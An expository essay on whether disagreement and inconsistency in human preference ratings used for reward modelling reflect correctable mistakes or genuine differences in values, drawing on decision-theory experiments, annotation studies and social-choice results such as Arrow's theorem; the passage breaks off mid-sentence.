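Showing an inconsistency to the person who made it may be the best test of whether it is a mistake. In the classic case, from 1952, the economist Maurice Allais presented the statistician Leonard Savage with two choices between gambles. In a well-known version of the problem, a person draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

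| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First choice, risky | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Second choice, safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble the person takes, so under Savage's sure-thing principle they should not affect the decision. The payoffs for the other tickets are the same in both choices, so anyone who takes the safe gamble in one should take it in the other. But many people take the safe gamble in the first choice, because it guarantees a million, and the risky one in the second.

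Savage broke his own principle in this way. After thinking it over, he changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were reasonable.

Slovic and Tversky put the dispute to 29 people in "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974). Each person made a similar pair of choices, read an argument for choosing the other way, and then chose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but researchers have since repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. About 41% broke the principle both before and after reading an argument. The rate held steady even though 65 people switched, because 32 of them began following the principle and 33 began breaking it.

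Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a result closer to Savage's view. They first showed 110 people, mostly students, several rules of choice. One was transitivity, the rule that anyone who chooses A over B and B over C should also choose A over C. For each rule, participants could either have it applied to a choice for them or make that choice themselves. On average, about 85% accepted each rule. Only about 10% accepted deliberately absurd opposites, such as choosing C over A after choosing A over B and B over C, so people weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw.

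The participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people tend to break the rules when choosing between them. Those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the researchers showed participants each case where their choices broke a rule they had accepted. The participants could change the choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict as it was.

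| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Make the same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Adding a third option should not reverse a choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Mixing the same lottery into both options should not reverse a choice | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |

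In the remaining cases, people made some other change, which often left a conflict. The three rules people upheld most firmly are also the ones that matter most for ratings. Reward modeling assumes that a rater ranks the same answers the same way each time, that the other answers on the screen don't affect that ranking, and that a rater who prefers A to B and B to C doesn't prefer C to A. On this evidence, people who break these rules mostly see it as a mistake and will correct it.

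The rule about mixing lotteries is closely related to Savage's principle, and people were much less willing to change their choices to fit it. So the two experiments disagree less than their main results suggest. They also differ in method. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), Nielsen and Rehbeck first asked people whether they endorsed the rules, stated in the abstract, while the rival approach directly presents people with arguments about particular choices. A person who has just endorsed a rule may feel some pressure to follow it.

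A follow-up by Nielsen and Rehbeck with 500 people online tested only the mixing rule and its absurd opposite. People changed their choices to fit the sensible rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit the absurd one equally often. Those who scored above average on a test of careful reasoning were about as likely to drop the sensible rule as to follow it. Some people who appear to be correcting a mistake may just be following the recommendation on the screen. Tiredness may also matter, since people in the laboratory left 31% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, although that difference could be chance.

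### Consistent today, different next month

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, presenting each choice in several ways. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers displayed both and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations, without asking the student to endorse a rule. They repeated the whole exercise with 237 of the students two to four weeks later.

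In 46% of cases where their answers conflicted, these 237 students revised them to agree. When the researchers asked them to reconsider answers that already agreed, the students changed only 1.9%, so being asked to reconsider was rarely enough to change their minds. By the end of the second session, students committed 8.4% of the possible inconsistencies, down from 22.4%. The share of possible cycles, in which a student's choices ran in a circle, fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

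One kind of inconsistency didn't decline. Some students chose differently between two investments depending on whether they had earlier turned down a safe option to reach that choice. They did so about 14% of the time at both the start and the end. They may really care about what they gave up. More generally, students who refused to make their answers agree said 57% of the time that the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. A developer who forced every rater to be consistent would overrule some of these considered views.

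The revisions did not move everyone towards the same attitude to risk. Benjamin and colleagues found no clear change in average risk aversion, though simple counts suggested slightly more willingness to take risks. When students explained why they had changed an answer, they said in 46% of responses that they had made a mistake, and in another 38% that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. The researchers treat both as signs that people came to understand their preferences better. But students who gave the second reason may have meant that their preferences had actually changed.

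Students became much more consistent within a session, but their final choices still often differed between sessions a few weeks apart. This may be the most important result for ratings. Before any reconsideration, 68.1% of choices in the second session matched those in the first, and after it, 72.2% did. Most students faced different sums of money the second time, which could explain some of the changes. But among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose only from 72.5% to 77.7%.

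Showing raters where their own ratings conflict would therefore be an easy way to remove many errors, but it might not produce the stable score that reward modeling relies on. All of these experiments used gambles, which have exact odds and payoffs. Judgments about whether an answer is kind or evasive could be even less stable.

### A cycle with a good reason at every step

People can also contradict themselves without changing their minds at all. Suppose a rater compares three letters that explain a new diagnosis to a patient. The rater has read them all carefully and would give them these marks out of 10:

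| Letter | Completeness | Clarity | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 9 |

When comparing two letters, the rater decides by the quality on which they differ most. A is 6 marks more complete than B, while B leads by only 3 marks on each of the other qualities, so the rater picks A. Between B and C, the biggest difference is B's lead in clarity, so the rater picks B. Between C and A, it is C's lead in kindness, so the rater picks C. The rater therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

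A critique would not help here, because the rater already knows everything in the table. The rater could avoid the cycle by fixing the weight of each quality in advance, but the ranking would then depend on the weights: A comes first with 27 points if completeness counts double, and C comes first with 27 if kindness does. More facts about the situation might settle which weights to use, for instance that the patient will see a specialist tomorrow and mainly needs reassurance today. Without a fact like that, someone has to decide which quality matters more.

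Since the Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent a cycle, what the reward model learns depends on which comparisons the developers collect. Suppose the rater chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 73% of the time. If developers collect only A against B and B against C, the reward model will predict that the rater chooses A over C 88% of the time, but the rater actually chooses C 73% of the time. If developers collect all three comparisons equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts a 50% chance of either choice in each pair, even though the rater has a definite preference in all three.

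Cyclical preferences can distort scores even when no cycle is visible. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) shows that any set of average preference strengths splits into a part that fits a ranking and a part that runs in a circle. Suppose the ranking part puts A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1 and A ahead of C by 2. Now add a circular part that favours A over B, B over C and C over A by 1 each. A then leads B by 2, B leads C by 2 and A leads C by 1, so the rater's choices still fit the ranking A, B, C. But the best-fitting scores recover only the ranking part, so they put A ahead of B by 1 instead of 2 and ahead of C by 2 instead of 1. The rater's choices would form a cycle only if each circular preference were stronger than 2.

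Singh and Davidov note that researchers disagree about how common real cycles are, since random errors can also produce them. The experiments on reconsideration suggest that people mostly want to get rid of their cycles. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants changed their choices to remove 66% of cycles, and the students in the retirement experiment agreed to rank the options in 73% of cases. Groups can also have cycles when every member is consistent, but those come from combining the members' preferences.

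### When two answers cannot be ranked

Contradictory ratings don't always need fixing if some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. A rater who chooses one letter today and the other tomorrow would then have made no mistake.

Philosophers often defend this view by imagining a small improvement to one of the options. Suppose a rater can't decide between the complete letter, A, and the kind letter, C. If the two were equal in value, any improvement to A would make it the better letter. But if someone fixes a typing error in A, the rater will probably still be undecided. So the letters don't seem to have been equal.

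Some evidence suggests that people do experience some options as incomparable. When students in the experiment by Benjamin and colleagues refused to rank options that formed a cycle, they said in 45.6% of responses that they didn't know what they preferred, and in only 15% that the options were equally good. But in another 13.8% they said that ranking the options was too hard, and the researchers point out that people who say they don't know may not have tried hard enough. If ten more minutes of thought would give a rater a stable ranking, the options aren't incomparable for that rater.

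Incomparability can make a rater's choices form a cycle even when their preferences do not. Suppose the rating form requires a choice every time, and the rater has no preference between C and either version of A, the original or the corrected one. The rater picks the original A over C, later picks C over the corrected A, and finally picks the corrected A over the original. These choices form a cycle, but only the last expresses a preference. The first two were not mistakes, and asking the rater to reconsider them would be pointless.

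The problem is the form, and developers could add a "cannot judge" option, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. Leaving it out does more harm than a little added noise would. A reward model trained on all three choices fits them best with equal scores, which erases the one judgment the rater was sure of, that the letter is better without the typing error. With the extra option, the model would learn only from that comparison.

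A fully informed rater may find a kind letter and another letter incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Each letter still needs a score. Equal scores would not express incomparability, because if the letters were equally good, the smallest improvement to either would make it the better one. Unequal scores rank one letter above the other, and training will favour the higher-scoring letter although the rater never preferred it.

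## Do raters who share the same facts still disagree?

Two raters can each be perfectly consistent and still prefer different answers. Sometimes one of them has missed something and would change their mind if told about it. To find out how much disagreement comes from such gaps, researchers have to look at how often raters still disagree when they know the same things.

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who reason perfectly must agree on how likely a factual claim is to be true if they meet two conditions. First, they have a common prior, which means they would believe the same things if they had seen the same evidence. Second, each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The result holds even if they never compare evidence.

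Suppose two such raters want to know whether a court case cited in an answer exists. Both start at 50%, and each privately runs an independent check that gives the right result 80% of the time. One check finds the case and the other doesn't, so the raters announce estimates of 80% and 20%. Each can infer the other's result from the announced estimate. Because the checks are equally reliable, the conflicting results cancel out, and both raters return to 50%.

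Aumann's theorem covers only beliefs about facts, so it doesn't imply that these raters will agree on how good an answer is. Even if both are right about the probabilities, one may think that an answer with a 50% chance of citing a fictional case is worthless, while the other thinks it's a useful lead for a lawyer who will look the case up anyway.

Real raters don't meet the theorem's conditions either, because they start from different assumptions and don't fully trust each other's reasoning. They may still disagree about a plain fact after a long conversation, so a disagreement that survives discussion doesn't prove that they have different values. The fully informed rater avoids this complication by already knowing whether the case exists, rather than having to estimate it.

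### Why raters disagree about AI answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two collections of ratings to find out why people disagree about which answer is better. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher score in each of about 12,000 pairs as a preference. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement, so the researchers added them back.

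A pair of answers counts as divided here if raters preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Raters were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other.

The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded what seemed to have caused each split.

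| Cause of the split | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Told to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other imitates a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
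| Taste in writing | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | The wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for someone who overheard the phrase | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a hostile question | 20% | 0% |
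| Answering or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| What the AI can do | One model attempts a garbled sum and the other says it can't | 4% | 4% |

Many disagreements had more than one cause, so each column adds up to about 160%. The categories are also rough. When three of the researchers separately sorted the same 100 pairs, their agreement was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

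### Which of these disagreements could help end?

Critiques are the natural remedy for errors. If they resolved every split in which an error played a part, they would settle about 5% of all pairs in MultiPref (14% of the 39% that split raters) and 6% in HelpSteer2 (24% of the 24% that did). The real figures would probably be lower, because some of those pairs also differ in length or format and because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, people can notice the same error and disagree about how much it matters.

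Only the person who wanted a pretend server knows what they had in mind, and researching databases wouldn't reveal it. Asking that person would help the raters most, but they usually can't, because most of these requests came from strangers' conversations with chatbots. The model could ask, but it may lose points for doing so. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, an AI judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings of an unclear request, and 6.9 to answers that asked what the user meant. They also looked at the most divisive prompts in an existing benchmark. On six of those prompts, one of the models had asked for clarification, and the model that asked lost on five.

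Raters may disagree about length, format and style partly because they lack information about the user, and not only because their tastes differ, which a critique can't correct. The person who overheard the phrase "Schrödinger's cat" knows how much physics they have studied, but the raters have to guess. If two raters learned that the user was twelve, they would probably agree more about which explanation was better, provided they were choosing for the user and not for themselves. A model that has information about its user can also give short answers to people who like them and long ones to people who don't, so nobody has to decide which length is better in general.

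Refusals are harder because the answer can affect someone other than the user. Asking a pet owner what they want doesn't settle whether the model should describe physical punishment, since the pet bears the consequences. Some raters would change their minds if they knew whether such punishment works and what it does to animals, but others would still disagree about how much the animal's pain should count.

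Disputes over safety and kinds of refusal were common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, probably because MultiPref includes prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. The share of disagreement that helping raters could remove therefore depends heavily on what users ask, so the table can't give one figure for RLHF as a whole.

### A split vote can still produce a confident reward

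Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model mostly doesn't give two answers similar scores when raters are split between them. They trained one model on HelpSteer2 to predict average scores on the 1-to-5 scale. On new pairs, its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and by 0.86 when most raters considered the answers tied. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie.

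Training on every individual rating, instead of one combined verdict for each pair, didn't solve the problem. The standard reward models were slightly worse than chance at telling strongly divided pairs from the rest. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated, so it relies on general patterns. If raters usually prefer longer answers, it may give a long answer a large lead even on a question where they are split over length, although the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to that question's votes alone, would give only a small lead.

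Zhang and colleagues also trained models that predict a spread of opinion for each answer as well as an average. These models predicted which answer raters preferred about as well as standard reward models did, and they were modestly better than chance at spotting the strongly divided pairs. The best scored between 0.58 and 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratings therefore contain some information about where people disagree, which standard reward models discard.

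AI judges have the same weakness. In MultiPref, an AI judge picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed and 73.8% of the pairs on which they disagreed.

### How much of it is people disagreeing with themselves?

Some of the disagreement between raters comes from individual inconsistency. A person who labels the same comment differently on two occasions will disagree at least once with any rater who gives it the same label both times. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much disagreement would remain without this inconsistency.

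They assumed that each person has a usual label for each item and gives some other label with probability $p$. For a yes-or-no question, two labels from the same person differ when exactly one of them is unusual. The rate of self-contradiction, $r$, is therefore:

$$r = 2p(1-p)$$

One of their datasets has 1.8 million online comments and about 100,000 cases where a person rated the same comment twice. When 55% to 60% of raters called a comment toxic, people who rated it twice contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. Solving the formula gives $p = 0.176$, so about one label in six differed from the person's usual label.

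The researchers then imagined a perfect classifier, which always gives the majority's label, and asked how often individual raters would agree with it.

| Task | Agreement with the majority, all labels | Usual labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a word in a sentence | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| What a photo shows | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| How adult a web page is | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Whether an article is credible | 49.1% | 62.6% |

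Removing the inconsistency in each person's labels made a large difference only for credibility, and even there more than a third of people's usual labels went against the majority. Gordon and colleagues used other measures for toxic comments and found a similar result. When a person usually judged a comment toxic, the majority agreed only about half the time.

A rater's usual label can still be uninformed. The credibility ratings came from 26 freelancers, and a freelancer who knows little about the subject may trust the same misleading article every time. Nobody in that dataset rated an article twice, so the researchers had to infer people's usual labels from patterns across raters. Their method separates steady disagreement from random disagreement, but it can't show whether the steady disagreement comes from differences in values or in knowledge.

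### When raters see more

Researchers can test this by giving raters more information and seeing whether their answers converge. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tried this with a task that has little to do with values. People read one statement and judged how likely it made a second one. Most pairs of statements produced a single cluster of answers, but about 20% produced two sizeable clusters. In one case, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

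To test whether raters disagreed because they filled in missing details differently, the researchers took sentences from Wikipedia, changed one word in each, and varied how much of the original passage people saw. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when people saw only the two words to 0.41 with the two sentences and 0.56 with the whole paragraph. For example, people who saw only the words mostly agreed that "boating" may or may not imply "picnicking". After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group thought the text contradicted a version about picnicking, and a smaller group thought it still left the matter open.

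Long passages are also tiring, and careless reading would raise the variance too, so Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the result exploratory. They also measured how much better several clusters fitted the ratings than one, which carelessness should affect less. That measure rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences and was about the same for paragraphs (0.22), so more context at least didn't reduce disagreement.

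Chen and Zhang (2023) offer a possible explanation in *Judgment Sieve*. They asked people to judge how similar two words are, or how toxic a comment is, by marking the range of scores they would accept. A wide range shows that a rater is unsure, while ranges that don't overlap show that raters disagree. For example, one rater might accept any score from 2 to 6 and another any score from 4 to 8. After reading the preceding comment, they might narrow their ranges to 2 to 3 and 7 to 8. Both would then be more certain, but no score would be acceptable to both.

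In the experiment, people's ranges narrowed when they saw an example sentence for each word, or the comment that an online reply was answering. Average disagreement rose by 2% for words and 3.5% for comments, but these increases could be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suggest that context may have made the comments clearer and exposed differences over what "toxic" means.

Written rules were more successful. Small groups discussed their ratings and wrote guidelines, for instance that statements about policies are not toxic if they aren't about people. New raters who read the guidelines disagreed 22% less about the most divisive word pairs and 11% less about the most divisive comments. These were the most divisive tenth of only 50 items in each task, and the guidelines had no clear effect across all the items. Items chosen for extreme disagreement also tend to show less of it when measured again.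 That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because giving new raters context produced no significant improvement on the same items.

The rule about policies is a decision about what to count as toxic, not a fact that the earlier raters had overlooked, and another group could have decided differently. Raters who follow the same rule will agree more often, but someone still has to choose it.

### When raters talk to each other

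Discussion can do more than written context, because people can ask each other what they noticed. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 online workers for one of two tasks. The factual task was to judge whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place, and the more subjective task was to judge whether a product review was sarcastic. The researchers formed groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. Members discussed the case by text in two rounds, then privately chose a final answer or declared the case irresolvable.

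Discussion made people more accurate on the factual sentences with known answers. Workers in two small comparison groups reconsidered without discussion and showed no clear improvement, even when they could see that others disagreed. *Cicero* (2019) describes a similar system for live argument that raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on the same kind of task. So discussion does close information gaps. Some participants said that others had pointed out words they had overlooked or assumptions they had made without noticing.

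Groups were less likely to reach agreement when members blamed the dispute on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. This suggests that facts can't resolve some disagreements, although members gave these explanations after the discussion. Someone who has just failed to persuade two strangers may well decide that the matter was subjective.

Disputes about sarcasm were also no less likely to end in agreement than disputes about where people had lived, and if anything slightly more likely. This is evidence against dividing disagreements into factual ones that discussion can settle and subjective ones that it can't. But Schaekermann and colleagues had offered a bonus for each case where the whole group chose the correct answer, so members had some reason to conform.

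Ratings that people make alone after a discussion are better evidence that the discussion helped. In *FACTPICO* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2024), two senior medical students checked whether AI-written summaries of clinical trials described the patients, treatments, comparisons and outcomes accurately. Their agreement was low at first. The researchers clarified the instructions, which helped, and then had the students discuss their main disagreements. Afterwards, the students rated 15 more summaries separately.

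| What the students rated | Agreement on all 75 summaries | Agreement on the last 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Treatment | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Comparison | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Outcome | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Here too, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The students had also had more practice by the end, and two people rating 15 texts is a small test. But they made the later ratings independently, so they weren't just deferring to each other.

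Some disagreement remained, and the students' written explanations suggest why. One student noticed that a summary had left out a drug given to patients with both treatments, but still rated the description as accurate because the omission didn't seem very important. Another careful reader could notice the same omission and mark the summary down. The students agreed most (0.86) on whether something the AI had added was correct, a question that leaves less room for judgments about importance.

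### Agreement within a group and between groups

If discussion produced agreement mainly by uncovering facts, separate groups that discussed the same material should reach similar conclusions. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported a test of this in which several panels of reviewers scored the same grant applications in a re-creation of the US National Institutes of Health's review process.

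Before discussion, individual reviewers barely agreed (0.08, where 0 is again chance). After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67. Agreement between panels was −0.05, so knowing one panel's view of an application didn't help predict another's. A later study from the same project, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), found that an application's outcome seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on the research it proposed.

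This has at least two possible explanations. Each panel may have followed its most persuasive speaker, in which case its members agreed without learning much. Or each panel may have noticed different strengths and flaws, and might have reached the same verdict as the others if it had heard their points. An assistant that collected the points from every panel could help close that second kind of gap, which is a gap in information.

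Hiring experts is not enough to produce agreement. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed about 29% of removed posts. In GDPval, a 2025 OpenAI test of professional work, experienced people compared pieces of work from their own occupation. Pairs of graders agreed only about 71% of the time, even though they saw the same request and the same work. Some graders may have missed errors that others caught, so this figure doesn't measure how much fully informed professionals would disagree.

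### What would better-informed people want?

Political scientists have tried to estimate how opinions would change if everyone knew more, and their results are some of the best evidence that apparent differences in values depend on facts. In "Uninformed Votes" (1996), Larry Bartels studied six US presidential elections. He used well-informed voters to estimate how less-informed people of similar backgrounds would have voted if they had known as much. He estimated that this knowledge would have changed a person's probability of voting for a given candidate by about 10 percentage points on average.

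Many of these changes cancelled out across the electorate, but not all. Bartels estimated that sitting presidents did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost 2 points better. In 1998, Scott Althaus applied the same approach to opinions about policy and found that the majority would change sides on some questions.

This method assumes that knowledge causes the difference in opinion between informed and uninformed people of similar backgrounds. But people who follow politics closely may already have had different values, or may have picked up their party's opinions along with the facts.

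Martin Gilens avoided this problem in "Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences" (2001) by giving facts to randomly chosen survey respondents. Some learned that crime had been falling, and others learned how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. Those facts changed how much people wanted the government to spend on prisons and aid, and the effect was greatest among people who already knew a lot about politics. A rater can therefore be well informed in general and still lack the one fact that matters. This supports using assistants that look things up.

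Informed people may still disagree. If better information lowered support for a policy from 60% to 45%, the majority would change sides, but the public would be more evenly divided than before. Gilens's results show that some preferences are based on mistakes, but not that mistakes explain disagreement. To show that, a study would have to find that people with opposing views move closer together when they learn the same facts.

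"AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation" (Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing this. An AI mediator read a small group's opinions on a social or political question and drafted a statement the group might endorse. The members criticised the draft, and the AI revised it. Across 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and group members' views often moved closer together. The researchers got similar results with a representative sample of the British public.

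The mediator worked from the members' opinions and didn't set out to teach them facts, so it's hard to say why the members converged. They may have learned something from each other's reasons or become more willing to compromise. A skilful draft can also win support by avoiding whatever divides the group. As the grant panels suggest, we could check this by giving the same question to many separate groups with a similar mix of opinions. If the groups are mostly correcting mistakes, their final views should resemble one another more than their starting views did.

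## What is lost when disagreeing raters are combined into one reward?

Standard RLHF gives each answer a single score, even when raters who know the same facts disagree. Suppose we score answers by how much good they do each rater. Answer A is worth 1 to every rater, while Answer B is worth 10 in 40% of ratings and 0 in the other 60%. Raters who pick the answer worth more to them choose A 60% of the time, even though B is worth four times as much on average.

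The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the choices. It puts A ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and the lead would be the same even if B were worth 10,000 to the people who like it. Training can then magnify the lead. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model ($\beta = 0.1$), it multiplies the odds of A over B by about 58.

Whether a critique would help depends on why so many raters gave B a zero. If B is code that fixes a bug and 60% of raters missed the fix, a critique that points it out would turn their zeros into tens, and everyone would prefer B. Even if the critique persuaded only one in six of those raters, B would draw level.

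B might instead be an answer full of jokes that 60% of raters find useless. They have already noticed the jokes, so a critique gives them no mistake to correct, and the vote stays at 60 to 40.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a more serious case of differing needs. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks its customers which answers they find helpful. Most come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This saves most students a little time, but some low-income students may never learn how they could afford college. The high-income raters haven't made a mistake, since the information is useless to them.

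Calling B better on average assumes that one person's 10 is ten times another person's 1, and we can't confirm that from people's choices between answers. Averaging also gives more weight to people with stronger preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to a small group with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Oversight or taste?

A developer who sees only a 60–40 vote can't tell whether the missed bug fix or the unwanted jokes caused the split. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove more generally that anonymous choices between two answers reveal the balance of opinion and little else. An even split could mean that raters are wavering, that they form two fixed camps, or that nobody has a preference but the form makes them choose an answer.

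Two changes to the form would separate these cases: the "cannot judge" option would identify people with no preference, and asking each person the same question twice would show who wavers. In a 60–40 vote, two different raters disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Raters would contradict themselves just as often when asked again if each one wavered with the same 60–40 odds, but never if they all had fixed opinions.

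Even an opinion that a rater holds consistently can be based on an oversight. To check for this, the developer has to show raters a critique and ask them again, which works only if they don't simply defer to the critique.

### Three consistent raters, one inconsistent group

With three or more answers, a group's preferences can be inconsistent even if each rater's are consistent. Suppose someone asks a chatbot what to do about a noisy neighbour, and three raters rank three answers.

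| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Talk to them | Write a note | Call their landlord |
| Rater 2 | Write a note | Call their landlord | Talk to them |
| Rater 3 | Call their landlord | Talk to them | Write a note |

Two of the three raters prefer talking to writing, two prefer writing to calling, and two prefer calling to talking. Whichever answer the chatbot gives, there is another that two of the raters prefer. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the French mathematician who described the problem in 1785.

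As with one rater's cycle, the Bradley-Terry formula gives all three answers the same score. In the best fit, each answer's total predicted wins equal its actual wins. Each answer wins two votes against one rival and one against the other, which is three of its six comparisons. If the scores differed, the formula would predict more than three wins for the highest-scoring answer.

A tie is a fair result for such a symmetrical vote. But the formula also produces a tie when nobody cares which answer they get. In both cases, the ratings don't change the relative chances of the three answers, so which one the chatbot gives depends on its earlier training.

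*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that when there are no ties, a set of scores can match every majority preference only if those preferences contain no cycles. With three answers, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. If at least three raters each draw a ranking at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This remains true when some answers are more popular than others, provided the difference in popularity is bounded.

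These results are less alarming than they sound. A cycle among bad answers does little harm, because training pushes the model towards the best ones. Suppose one answer beats any given rival in 99% of ratings, and there are 10,000 rivals. Under the assumptions that Liu and colleagues make, a panel of three raters will probably prefer at least one rival by two votes to one, but a panel of 101 will almost never prefer any of them, however many cycles there are among the worse answers.

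### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, and imposed three conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how its members order X and Y, and not on what they think of Z.
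- No single member dictates the ranking.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all three.

In RLHF, whether X scores higher than Y can depend on whether a third answer, Z, is included. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, which here means an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. Suppose three raters rank X first, Y second and Z last, while two raters rank Y first, Z second and X last. X wins 60% of the time against each rival. Y wins only 40% of the time against X but always beats Z, so its average is 70%. Y therefore gets the top score, although most raters prefer X to Y. Without Z, X would have come first.

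Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the three who prefer X pretend to like Z more than Y, Y's average falls to 40% and X wins.

Arrow's theorem doesn't show that every way of combining preferences is unfair, or that all are equally bad. It doesn't apply to A and B, because majority rule meets every condition when there are only two options. It covers only rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, so a rule can still work well for groups whose preferences follow a pattern. It also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. A developer who knew how valuable each answer was to each person, on a common scale, could average those values. More facts about the world wouldn't provide that scale, so the theorem applies equally to fully informed raters.

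Reward models can even break the condition about unanimous preferences. When the model can give each answer any score, Borda count always respects a unanimous preference. But a real reward model calculates scores from features of the answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that if the score is a weighted sum of features, the Bradley-Terry fit can rank Y above X even when every rater prefers X.

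In their proof, X and Y are almost identical, and the raters disagree about several very different answers. The weights that best fit the big differences put X and Y in the wrong order, which adds little to the total error because their scores are so close. Ge and colleagues describe a rule that always respects unanimous preferences, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates them less often than the standard fit. Large reward models can adjust their features as well as the weights, so it's unclear how often this failure affects them.

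### How much can people lose?

Ranking answers in the wrong order matters little if they are almost equally good. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the size of the loss by dividing the best average value any model could achieve by the average value the trained model achieves. They call this ratio distortion. A distortion of 5 means that people get a fifth of the value they could have had.

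In this analysis, each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each person. Each person chooses between answers according to their own Bradley-Terry formula, with scores equal to $k$ times those values, so a higher $k$ means more reliable choices. At $k = 10$, a person picks an answer worth 0 over one worth 1 only about once in 22,000 tries.

Suppose just under 5% of raters consider one special answer worth 1 and all the others worthless. The remaining 95% consider the special answer worthless and each of the others worth 0.01. The small group almost always votes for the special answer, while the large group votes against it only slightly more than half the time, so every comparison splits evenly. No method could identify the special answer from these votes, yet its average value is about 0.048, five times that of any other.

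Gölz and colleagues use a similar example to prove that, if each rater makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

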